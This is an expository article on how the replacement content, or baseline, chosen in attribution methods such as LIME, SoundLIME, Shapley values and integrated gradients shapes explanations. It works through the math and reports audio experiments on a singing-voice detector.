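# Replacement Content in Attribution Methods, and Testing Explanations Against Known Ground Truth

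## How attribution works and why removed input must be replaced

Attribution methods explain individual outputs of machine-learning models. They assign a score to each part of an input, such as a patch of a photograph, a word in a document or a short stretch of a recording. The score represents how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers use the scores to check what a model relies on. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

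A model's output does not determine a single correct set of scores. Wang and colleagues note that the model returns one number, which the method has to divide among many parts, and that infinitely many divisions add up to that number. Every method therefore relies on some further convention. Most either remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, or compare the input with a reference that represents the absence of everything. Both approaches need something to replace the missing input, and the choice of replacement can change the scores.

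### A detector of singing

A small audio model shows where the difficulty comes from. Schlüter and Grill (2015), in *Exploring Data Augmentation for Improved Singing Voice Detection with Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect singing in recorded music. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency. To compute it, the software cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 46 milliseconds, one every 14 milliseconds, and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then pools the frequencies into 80 bands between 27.5 Hz and 8 kHz, spaced on the mel scale, which roughly matches how listeners perceive pitch. Finally, it takes logarithms, then shifts and rescales each band to have an average of zero and a variance of one over all the training music.

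The network receives 115 frames at a time, which cover about 1.6 seconds of music and contain 9,200 numbers. It returns the probability that a voice is present at the centre of the clip.

Suppose the network's output for one clip is 0.95, and someone wants to know which tenths of the clip were responsible. They can't just delete a tenth and see whether the output falls, because the network's final layers multiply a list of fixed length by a fixed table of weights. A clip shortened to 103 frames would produce no output. Closing the gap and adding more music from the end of the song would restore the length, but it would also shift the remaining music relative to the centre, which is the moment the network was trained to evaluate.

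Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that a model is a function of all its inputs, so its output is undefined when some of them are absent. They classify 26 explanation methods partly by how each handles this problem. A few methods train a separate model for every combination of input parts. For ten segments that means 1,024 networks, only one of which is the network being explained. Another approach is to train the model from the start on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to treat a certain value as "missing", but this helps only if the developer planned for it. Most of the remaining methods replace the removed parts with zeros, a grey patch, a blurred copy, the output of a generative model, or values from other examples with the results averaged.

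The fill is the content that replaces the removed part of a clip. The model responds to both the fill and the rest of the clip. Wang and colleagues likewise note that when the output falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost information or the disturbance that the removal introduced. Researchers call a systematic shift caused by this disturbance missingness bias. Removal can also create an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike anything in the training data. Few songs contain a rectangle of perfect silence in the middle of a phrase, and training did not determine how the network should respond to one.

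Silence is not a neutral fill either, because some classifiers treat it as a class of sound. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) blanked entire clips and gave them to general sound classifiers, two of which returned "Silence" as the top class.

### LIME and SoundLIME

The best-known masking method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text and images, and *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) adapted it to sound as SoundLIME.

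1. Divide the clip into segments, here ten stretches of time numbered 0 to 9.
2. Draw many random masks. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per segment: the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) removes segments 3, 4 and 7 and keeps the rest.
3. For each mask, build a clip that has the original sound where the mask has a one and the fill where it has a zero.
4. Run the detector on every masked clip and record its output.
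5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts those outputs from the masks alone. This is the surrogate model, and its weights are the attribution.

The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\Big[f(x_{z_k}) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big]^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th mask, $z_{k,i}$ is its entry for segment $i$, $x_{z_k}$ is the clip with that mask applied, $f$ is the detector's output, $w_0$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the weight of segment $i$. A large positive $w_i$ means that the output tends to be higher when segment $i$ is intact, and a negative $w_i$ means that the segment is evidence against singing. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many weights can be nonzero, and SoundLIME usually reports the top three segments.

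The factor $\pi(z_k)$ gives more influence to clips that resemble the original. It equals $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how fast influence fades with the distance $D$. The LIME paper describes $D$ as the distance between the two inputs. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, read the source code and found that it uses the distance between the two masks instead, which LIME's first author confirmed. They also found that the code fits the constant $w_0$, which the LIME paper had left out. With their settings, cosine distance and $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula gives a factor of 0.96 for a ten-segment mask that keeps nine segments, 0.65 for one that keeps seven, and less than 0.01 for one that keeps two. The factor doesn't depend on the fill, so a clip with three tenths under loud noise gets the same factor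 as a clip with the same three tenths silent, even if the detector reacts to them very differently.

SoundLIME's contribution is the choice of segments, which can be stretches of time, bands of frequency, or blocks bounded in both. For the 1.6-second detector, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon used 24 blocks, six in time by four in frequency, and 2,000 masks per explanation.

They also tried the method on two simpler detectors, a decision tree and a random forest (a vote among many trees), using one-second excerpts divided into ten segments. In one excerpt, the voice occupied only the first 0.4 seconds. The tree gave the excerpt an 80% probability of containing singing, but two of its three most influential segments (6, 5 and 3) were purely instrumental. The forest's most influential segments were 0, 2 and 6. From this and similar cases, the paper concluded that the tree, despite its 71.4% accuracy,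 responded to instruments and should not be trusted. That conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that the scores describe the tree correctly. A list like "6, 5, 3" can't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation.

The random choice of masks also affects the result, so two runs on the same clip can rank the segments differently. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) needed at least 50,000 masks before the singing detector's top three segments stopped changing, although ten segments allow only 1,024 different masks. Anyone comparing two fills has to rule out this sampling noise first.

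The same method works on the waveform, the raw series of air-pressure values that a loudspeaker plays back. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, cut recordings into 100-millisecond segments and replaced runs of one, three or five segments with either zeros or random noise until 20 to 40% of the recording was masked. They explained the model's output as log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the probability of the class. Log-odds spread out probabilities that bunch up near 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is only 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds. The researchers also replaced the linear surrogate with a random forest, which can represent segments that matter only in combination.

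### Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Let $x$ be the input, $N$ the set of its segments, and $b$ the baseline, which is a complete reference input. For a masking method, the baseline is the clip covered entirely by the fill. The expression $f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$ is the model's output when the segments in a set $S$ come from the original input and the rest come from the baseline.

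Occlusion is the simplest. It masks one segment at a time and takes the drop in output as that segment's score $a_i$:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus i};\,b_i)$$

Occlusion needs only eleven runs of the model for ten segments, but its scores can mislead when segments duplicate one another. Suppose two segments of a clip each contain a sung note clear enough to trigger the detector on its own. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal 1 when the note is intact and 0 when the fill covers it, and let the output be $u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2$, which is 1 unless both notes are covered. Masking either note alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both segments a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output.

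Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or payoff among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the name Baseline Shapley to the version in which an absent segment takes its value from a baseline:

$$s_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup i)-v(S)\big],\qquad v(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$$

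The score of segment $i$ is $s_i$, the number of segments is $n$, and $|S|$ is the number of segments in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when segment $i$ is added to those in $S$. If we start from the baseline and restore the segments one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in $S$ are restored before $i$. The score is the average change in output when segment $i$ is restored. In the example with two notes, whichever is restored first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each gets ½ on average. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the output for the real clip minus the output for the baseline.

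Calculating Shapley values exactly for ten segments takes 1,024 model runs, and each additional segment doubles that number. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, fits a linear surrogate much as LIME does. It gives the most weight to masks that remove almost nothing or almost everything, and it requires the surrogate to match the model's outputs for the intact clip and the fully masked one. Its standard implementation fills in the missing values from other data and averages the model's outputs over them, so a paper that reports Shapley values may not have used a single fixed baseline.

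These procedures are still used. *TRACE* (2026) applies Shapley values to audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. It masks small windows of the waveform and tracks the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

Integrated gradients take another route and mask nothing. The method appeared in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all values at once, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each value along the way:

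$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The subscript $i$ now refers to a single number in the input, such as one of the 9,200 cells of the spectrogram. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and the partial derivative measures how much the output changes when value $i$ changes slightly at that point. For the first of the two notes, the derivative is $1-u_2$, which equals $1-\alpha$ on the line, and the integral is again ½. The scores of all cells sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, as with Baseline Shapley, and a segment's score is the sum of its cells' scores. The method works only on models with usable gradients, which excludes decision trees. The 2017 paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and an embedding vector of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word).

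The baseline $b$ therefore appears in the formulas for occlusion, Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, and in every masked clip that LIME feeds to the model. Authors most often set it to zero, but in audio "zero" can mean several quite different sounds.

### What "zero" means in a recording

In a waveform, zero is digital silence. The middle of a stretch masked with zeros is therefore silent, though frames that straddle its edges still contain some of the neighbouring sound, and an abrupt cut can add a click. In a spectrogram before the logarithm, zero likewise means no energy at that time and frequency. García-Peguinho and colleagues insert their zeros at this stage, before computing the mel bands and taking the logarithm.

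Taking the logarithm changes what zero means. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so in a log spectrogram without further processing, zero stands for a magnitude of one, which may be loud or quiet depending on the scale of the recording. After the software normalises each band, as it does for the singing detector, zero stands for that band's average over the training music.

Schlüter and Grill clip magnitudes at $10^{-7}$ before taking the logarithm, so silence enters as about −16.1 if the logarithm is natural. In an invented but plausible example, a band averages −3 over the training set, with a standard deviation of 2. After normalisation, silence in that band becomes about −6.6, and a quiet passage at −7 becomes −2. If a researcher tries to remove the quiet passage by replacing its normalised values with zeros, the band rises from −7 to −3 on the logarithmic scale, which makes it roughly 55 times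 stronger. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues warn that zeros in a log-scaled mel-spectrogram may make quieter regions louder. To approach silence, the researcher would have to write in the lowest value instead.

The zeros in such a spectrogram produce a steady noise with the overall tone colour of the training songs. This noise may not be free of singing. Praher and colleagues report that voice is present in close to half of the Jamendo collection, the 93 songs on which they and others trained this detector, so the average that each zero represents draws about equally on sung and unsung music.

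The ambiguity also appears in the wider audio literature. In *SpecAugment* (2019), Park, Chan and colleagues describe a training technique that blanks out random stripes of a spectrogram. They note that masking with zero is the same as masking with the mean, because their spectrograms have an average of zero. *A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing* (2021), on the detection of faked voices, compares masking with zero and masking with each feature's average as separate techniques, and uses the name SpecAugment only for the first. The term "mean" is also ambiguous. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues use one average over all cells of the clip, while García-Peguinho and colleagues compute a separate average over time for each frequency.

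Two papers can thus report the same method with the same fill but replace the input with different content. Bolaños and colleagues describe a linear surrogate with zeros as a variant of LIME in the style of SoundLIME. Their zeros are silence in a waveform, while those in the later SoundLIME experiments on the singing detector are band averages in a normalised spectrogram. If the two sets of results disagree, the difference could come from the models, the data or the meaning of zero.

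An experiment can show whether the fill changes the explanation by keeping the model, clip and masks the same, changing only $b$, and comparing the scores. Finding out which of two conflicting explanations is right is much harder. A listener can report that a clip contains singing, but Bolaños and colleagues observe that people may be unable to pinpoint the moments that led them to that judgement, and a model may use different moments. Researchers often compute a faithfulness score instead, by removing the segments that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output drops. This removal also needs a fill, and García-Peguinho and colleagues call the procedure circular because it favours explanations made with the same fill as the test. Ground truth avoids this circularity because it consists of segments whose influence on the output is known in another way, for example because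 the researchers themselves spliced a voice into three tenths of an instrumental clip.

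## What the choice of baseline does mathematically

The effect of a baseline is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Researchers usually call each input value a feature. A feature could be the energy in one cell of a spectrogram or one column in a table of patients. Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, so if two explanations of the model disagree, the difference must come from the explanations.

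Occlusion replaces feature $i$ with its baseline value $b_i$. That changes one term of the sum from $w_i x_i$ to $w_i b_i$, so the output falls by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Baseline Shapley averages this change over every set of features that might already be in place, but in a linear model the change is the same for every set, and so is the average. For integrated gradients, the derivative equals $w_i$ everywhere on the line from baseline to input, and the formula multiplies it by $x_i - b_i$. All three methods therefore give the same score:

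$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

LIME arrives at it too, provided that it uses enough masks and doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights.

A model with weights (2, 1) and no constant outputs 5 for the input (1, 3). The table keeps the model and the input fixed and changes only the baseline value of the second feature.

| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | $f(x)-f(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
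| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Feature 2 ranks first with the baseline (0, 0), and feature 1 ranks first with (0, 2.5). Both rankings are correct. Suppose the features are sound levels in two frequency bands, where 0 is silence and 2.5 is the usual level of the second band. A level of 3 in the second band is far above silence but barely above normal, so feature 2 gets a larger score with the first baseline than with the second.

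Weights, or derivatives if the model isn't linear, need no baseline, but they measure something different from attributions that use one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to put the next euro. But if the person has put 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 euros of the predicted capital and the second for 10,000. These contributions are measured against a baseline of investing nothing.

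Derivatives also mislead when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$. Its derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034, which would make the feature look almost irrelevant.

### The blind spot

In the table's fourth row, feature 2 scores zero because its value equals its baseline value. The same happens in nonlinear models. As Ancona and colleagues show for occlusion with a baseline of zero, the score equals the feature's value times an average derivative. The same algebra works for other baselines and for the other two methods:

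$$a_i = (x_i-b_i)\times\big(\text{average of } \partial f/\partial x_i \text{ on the way from } b_i \text{ to } x_i\big)$$

The methods differ only in what the other features do in the meantime. Occlusion leaves them at their input values and integrated gradients moves them all together, while Baseline Shapley averages over cases in which some are at the input and the rest at the baseline. If $x_i = b_i$, the first factor is zero and so is the score, however large the second factor is. For the masking methods this holds even without derivatives, because "removing" the feature leaves the input unchanged and the model returns the same output. (LIME is a slight exception: if the model isn't linear, the fit can give such a feature a small weight.)

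Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. A model may correctly predict great danger from that value, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance. Likewise, a black baseline gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale in an image. If silence were the baseline for an audio model trained to find dropouts, the short gaps left by a faulty connection, the silent samples would all score zero even though they are the model's evidence.

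This behaviour is intentional. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) states it as a formal property called missingness, which requires a feature equal to its reference value to score zero. That is sensible if the reference value marks something as absent. But the baseline usually has to use an ordinary value, and Ancona and colleagues point out that the model then can't distinguish a placeholder from a real input with the same value.

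### When features interact

In a linear model, changing the baseline of one feature affects only that feature's score. This is not true when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, let $f = x_1x_2$ and let the input be (2, 3), so the output is 6.

From the baseline (0, 0), restoring either feature alone leaves the product at 0, and restoring the other one then raises it to 6. Each feature comes second in half of the orderings, so the Shapley values are (3, 3). Now change the baseline to (1, 0):

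- If feature 1 comes first, the product goes from 1 × 0 to 2 × 0, a gain of 0. Feature 2 then raises it to 6.
- If feature 2 comes first, the product goes from 1 × 0 to 1 × 3, a gain of 3. Feature 1 then adds the other 3.

The averages are 1.5 for feature 1 and 4.5 for feature 2. The baseline of feature 2 was 0 in both cases, but its score has risen from 3 to 4.5 because feature 1 has a different baseline. The general formulas make the dependence explicit:

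$$s_1 = \tfrac12(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2),\qquad s_2 = \tfrac12(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1)$$

The fill in one segment of a masked recording can therefore change the score of another segment whose sound is unchanged.

Integrated gradients give the same scores as Shapley values for this product. Occlusion gives (6, 6) from the first baseline and (3, 6) from the second. Each pair adds up to more than the total change because occlusion counts the joint effect more than once. For other functions, Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 into 180 and 36, and Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46.

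The difference arises because the two methods run the model on different inputs. Baseline Shapley keeps some segments of the input and replaces the others with the baseline. Integrated gradients blends the whole input with the whole baseline. If the baseline is a silent waveform, the blends are the full recording at lower volumes, and the training data may well have included similar recordings. A recording with silent gaps is less like the training data. The same baseline can therefore cause problems in one method but not in the other.

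### Kinds of baseline

Every baseline rests on an assumption about what it means for information to be missing. The middle column of the table shows what each kind of baseline would put into the singing detector's mel-spectrogram.

| Baseline | Content for the singing detector | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Silence, or the training average of each band | One particular value means "nothing here" |
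| Average of the input | The clip's own mean level in every cell | Evidence lies in departures from the clip's overall level |
| Blur | The clip smeared across nearby times and frequencies | Evidence lies in fine detail |
| Noise | Random values | Evidence lies in structure, which noise lacks |
| Furthest input | Each cell moved to the end of its range farthest from its real value | Absence is the opposite of what is there |
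| Maximum entropy | A spectrogram that leaves the detector undecided | Absence is whatever the model finds uninformative |
| Draws from the data, averaged | Excerpts from other music | A missing value could be any value in the data |
| Conditional draws, averaged | Excerpts that fit the part of the clip that remains | A missing value must suit what remains |

Constant baselines always have the blind spot, and some are also impossible as inputs. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict physical fields, recommends an average instead of zero for quantities such as density and permeability, which can't be zero. Averages have weaknesses too. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of a large photograph collection is a uniform grey image, which doesn't look like a typical photograph. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, warns that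 the average of a dataset is skewed towards its most common class.

Blurring hardly changes a value that resembles its neighbours, so that value gets little credit. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards fine detail. For example, blurring a spectrogram along the time axis would barely change a long steady note but would smear out a drum hit. An explanation using this blur would tend to favour the drum hit, even if the model relied on the note.

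*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) contrasts a baseline of zeros, meaning no brain signal, with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of real recordings but none of their patterns in time. A single sample of noise will match the input in a few places by chance, and those places get scores near zero. Averaging over many samples reduces this effect.

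The baseline furthest from the original input avoids the blind spot because every value differs from the original as much as possible. For a black-and-white drawing, it is the photographic negative. But a negative shows the same outlines as the original, so Sturmfels and colleagues and Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, object that this baseline doesn't represent missing information.

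Tan also observes that "neutral" can mean uninformative to people, to the dataset or to the model. A black image may look empty to a person but be strong evidence for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan's alternative is defined by the model's own output, as the input with the highest entropy:

$$b^* = \arg\max_b\Big[-\sum_c p_c(b)\log p_c(b)\Big]$$

Here $p_c(b)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the input $b$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, which for a detector with two classes means 50% each. The search starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the entropy. The formula doesn't require the result to resemble real data, so the input that makes the detector most uncertain could be a pattern that no recording would produce.

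### Averages over real data

Instead of inventing a baseline, researchers can use other examples from the data. Random-baseline Shapley computes Baseline Shapley values from many such examples and averages them. Expected gradients do the same for integrated gradients:

$$EG_i = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

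The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $D$ is the collection from which the software draws baselines, and $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At each step, the software draws one baseline from $D$ and one point on the line between that baseline and the input. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$.

For a linear model, averaging over many baseline draws does not remove the blind spot. The average of $w_i(x_i-b_i)$ over all draws is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average of $b_i$, which is what a single baseline at the data average would give. A feature with an average value therefore still scores zero, even though it differs from the baseline in some draws. Nonlinear models can avoid this, because positive and negative contributions need not cancel.

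Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out two drawbacks. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of draws, and the researcher can no longer choose the output to compare against. The researcher must also choose the collection $D$. For the singing detector, $D$ could contain all music or only instrumental music, and the scores would differ.

These draws ignore the part of the input that remains. A masked clip might combine the first half of a ballad with the second half of a heavy-metal song. Each half is real, but the combination may be unlike anything in the training data. Conditional draws avoid such combinations by using only values that are plausible given what remains. To evaluate the first half of the ballad, the software would average the detector's outputs over likely continuations of that ballad.

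The disadvantage is that conditional draws can credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that returns $y^2$ and never uses its other input, $x$. In nearly all of the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, with equal frequency, so the average output is about 2.5. There is also one very rare example with $x=5$ and $y=5$, for which the output is 25. To explain that example with Shapley values, we need the expected output for each set of known features:

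- With nothing known, it is about 2.5.
- With only $y=5$ known, it is 25.
- With only $x=5$ known, it is also 25, because the data contain no other example with $x=5$, and that one has $y=5$.

Whichever feature comes first gets the whole rise of 22.5, and the other gets nothing. On average each gets 11.25, although $x$ has no influence on the model. Baseline Shapley would give $x$ zero with any baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. A person checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, such as sex, could be seriously misled.

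In audio, an intake of breath usually precedes a sung phrase. If the software keeps the breath and fills in the rest of the recording with likely continuations, most of them will contain singing, and the detector's average output will rise. The breath then gets a positive score even if the detector responds only to the notes.

Some researchers accept this result because they want to know what they can learn about the prediction from a feature, while others want to know how the model uses the feature. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) summarises a causal argument for the second group: removing a feature is an intervention, which should break its links with the other features, so conditioning on them is a mistake. For debugging a detector, this argument seems right to the extent that the model gives meaningful outputs for the unusual combinations that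 result. Conditional draws are also hard to use in practice because two clips of music almost never share exact values. With exact matching, a clip matches only itself, and all features get equal scores. Conditional draws for audio therefore need a looser definition of a match or a model that generates the missing sound, and that choice also affects the scores.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

Some researchers hold that one baseline is right in principle, even if it is hard to find. They start from the premise that a baseline should contain no evidence for or against the output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, conclude that for a two-class classifier the baseline must lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs to which the model gives a probability of 0.5. They add that it should lie within the range of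 the real data, where training has shaped the model, and be the closest such point to the input. Otherwise, the straight line used by integrated gradients may cross the boundary several times and mix the effects of unrelated parts of it.

Their search procedure moves a real example towards a randomly chosen example of the class that the model currently considers less likely. The step is larger when the probability is further from 0.5, and the process repeats until the probability is close enough. The guidelines then recommend the closest of the boundary points found this way. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes much the same conditions for medical data: a nearly neutral output, a realistic input and a small distance from the case being explained.

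The linear example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose the model's output is log-odds, and add a constant of −2.5, so that $f = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$. The constant doesn't affect the scores, and the decision boundary is where $f=0$. The baselines (0, 2.5) and (1.25, 0) both lie on this boundary. For the input (1, 3), the first gives scores of (2, 0.5) and the second gives (−0.5, 3). Both baselines are perfectly neutral, but the scores differ on which feature matters more and on whether feature 1 counts for or against the class. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't determine which baseline to use, and neither does maximum entropy, which for two classes selects the same boundary.

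Choosing the closest point does settle it. The shortest route from (1, 3) to the boundary ends at (0, 2.5), and in general the scores become

$$a_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

In this example, feature 1 gets four times the score of feature 2 for every input. All scores have the same sign, so no feature can count as evidence against the predicted class. Morasso and colleagues regard positive scores as an advantage because they make the sign unambiguous, but such scores cannot show whether a guitar solo lowered the detector's output.

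The closest point also depends on the units. If we multiply feature 2 by ten and divide its weight by ten, the model makes the same predictions, but the scores change from (2, 0.5) to about (2.49, 0.01). Sundararajan and Najmi list independence from units among the properties a method should have, so a model's explanation shouldn't change when someone records temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so their scores won't follow the simple formula, but distance will still depend on scale. For example, the neutral clip closest to the input as a waveform may not be the closest as a log-scaled spectrogram. Morasso and colleagues tested their rule only with integrated gradients and only on synthetic data, which they acknowledge as its main limitation.

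The opposing view is that every attribution is a comparison with a baseline, so attributions with different baselines answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, and is a failure only if the researcher conceals the baseline or presents the scores as the one true explanation. *OperatorSHAP* likewise recommends publishing the baseline with the scores, and warns that scores from different baselines may not even correlate.

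On this view the blind spot can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a rejected loan applicant who can't become younger but might get a diploma. If the baseline has the applicant's real age, age scores zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* also uses a deliberately chosen baseline, comparing slides with tumours to patches from slides without them. For singing, the equivalent would be the same song's instrumental backing.

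*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with work on a physical system. The researchers trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They could calculate reference explanations from these known equations, without the network. They needed separate references for derivatives, for methods with a built-in baseline and for methods with a chosen one, because these measure different things even when the system is fully understood. A forecast of a continuous quantity has no decision boundary, so the rule of Morasso and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

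The mathematics supports the second view. A model does not determine a single baseline unless someone adds a convention, such as a measure of distance. Some questions are still poor ones, because a comparison with an input far outside the training data may reflect arbitrary behaviour of the model, even if the researcher reports it openly. Sarpong and Commey themselves write that a baseline of zeros is "almost always wrong" for images. Insisting on realistic baselines is therefore still worthwhile, even without claiming that there is only one.

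Checking the model's output at the baseline shows how much of a score the attributions explain. If a detector returns 0.95 for a clip and 0.70 for silence, Shapley values or integrated gradients with silence as the baseline explain only the 0.25 difference. They do not explain why silence gets 0.70.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. One item is the baseline or, if the study draws baselines from a collection, that collection and the number of draws. Another is whether the method replaces absent content with fixed values, values drawn independently, or values that depend on what remains. The other items include the exact output being explained, the segment size and the number of samples. For audio, "a baseline of zeros" would satisfy the baseline item only if the study also stated at which processing stage it inserted the zeros.

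## Audio experiments that change only the fill

The formulas show that a fill can change an explanation, but not how large the change is for a trained audio model. Mishra and colleagues changed the fill and compared the resulting SoundLIME explanations. García-Peguinho and colleagues also changed the fill, but they recorded how the models responded to the masked clips and did not compute explanations.

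### Five fills for the singing detector

In 2020, Mishra and colleagues ran their experiment on Schlüter and Grill's network, then a state-of-the-art detector. They retrained it in newer software, and its error rate on the Jamendo test material was 8.4%, against 8.1% for the original. The test music came from 16 Jamendo songs and 20 songs in the RWC popular music collection, most of which is in Japanese. They cut each 1.6-second excerpt into ten segments, either stretches of time or bands of frequency. SoundLIME then listed the three segments with the largest weights, positive or negative.

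They compared five fills:

- zero
- the lowest value anywhere in the dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the average of all cells in the excerpt
- Gaussian noise, normalised with the mean and standard deviation of each band in the Jamendo training songs

The paper groups zero with the two minima as "near silent". In a normalised spectrogram, however, zero is a band's average level, so it should behave more like the excerpt's mean. The noise is probably loud. For example, in a band with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, noise centred on 0 before normalisation is centred on 1.5 afterwards, well above the usual level of the music.

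The researchers first tested how many masks they needed to rule out sampling noise. They explained 400 Jamendo excerpts and 500 RWC excerpts five times each, with zero as the fill, and counted the different segments across the five lists. The count is three if all five runs agree, and at most ten. They tried nine numbers of masks, from 1,000 to 70,000. With 50,000 or more, the median count for Jamendo was four, and they used 70,000 to compare fills.

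There are only 1,024 different masks, so 70,000 draws repeat each one about 68 times on average. Running every mask once, weighted by how often the sampler would draw it, would have eliminated the sampling noise with about a seventieth of the model runs. Sampling makes more sense for the 24 time-frequency blocks of the first SoundLIME paper, which allow 16.8 million masks. Mishra (2020) reports in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, that explanations with those blocks became stable at 5,000 to 10,000 masks.

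The stability check also limits how much disagreement sampling noise can explain. If only four segments appear across five lists of three, any two of those lists share at least two segments. So for a typical excerpt, two fills whose lists share one segment or none differ by more than sampling noise. The dataset minimum was an exception, because its lists remained unstable at 70,000 masks in three of the four combinations of music collection and segment type, and the researchers dropped it from their larger comparison.

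Mishra and colleagues print the lists for eight excerpts, four of which contain singing. For one excerpt, which the detector gave a 91.5% probability of singing, the list contained segments 1, 4 and 3 when the fill was zero, and 5, 7 and 8 when it was the excerpt's mean. The table below shows how many segments each pair of fills has in common across all eight excerpts, out of a possible 24.

| | Dataset minimum | Excerpt minimum | Excerpt mean | Noise |
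|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Dataset minimum | | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Excerpt minimum | | | 6 | 9 |
| Excerpt mean | | | | 7 |

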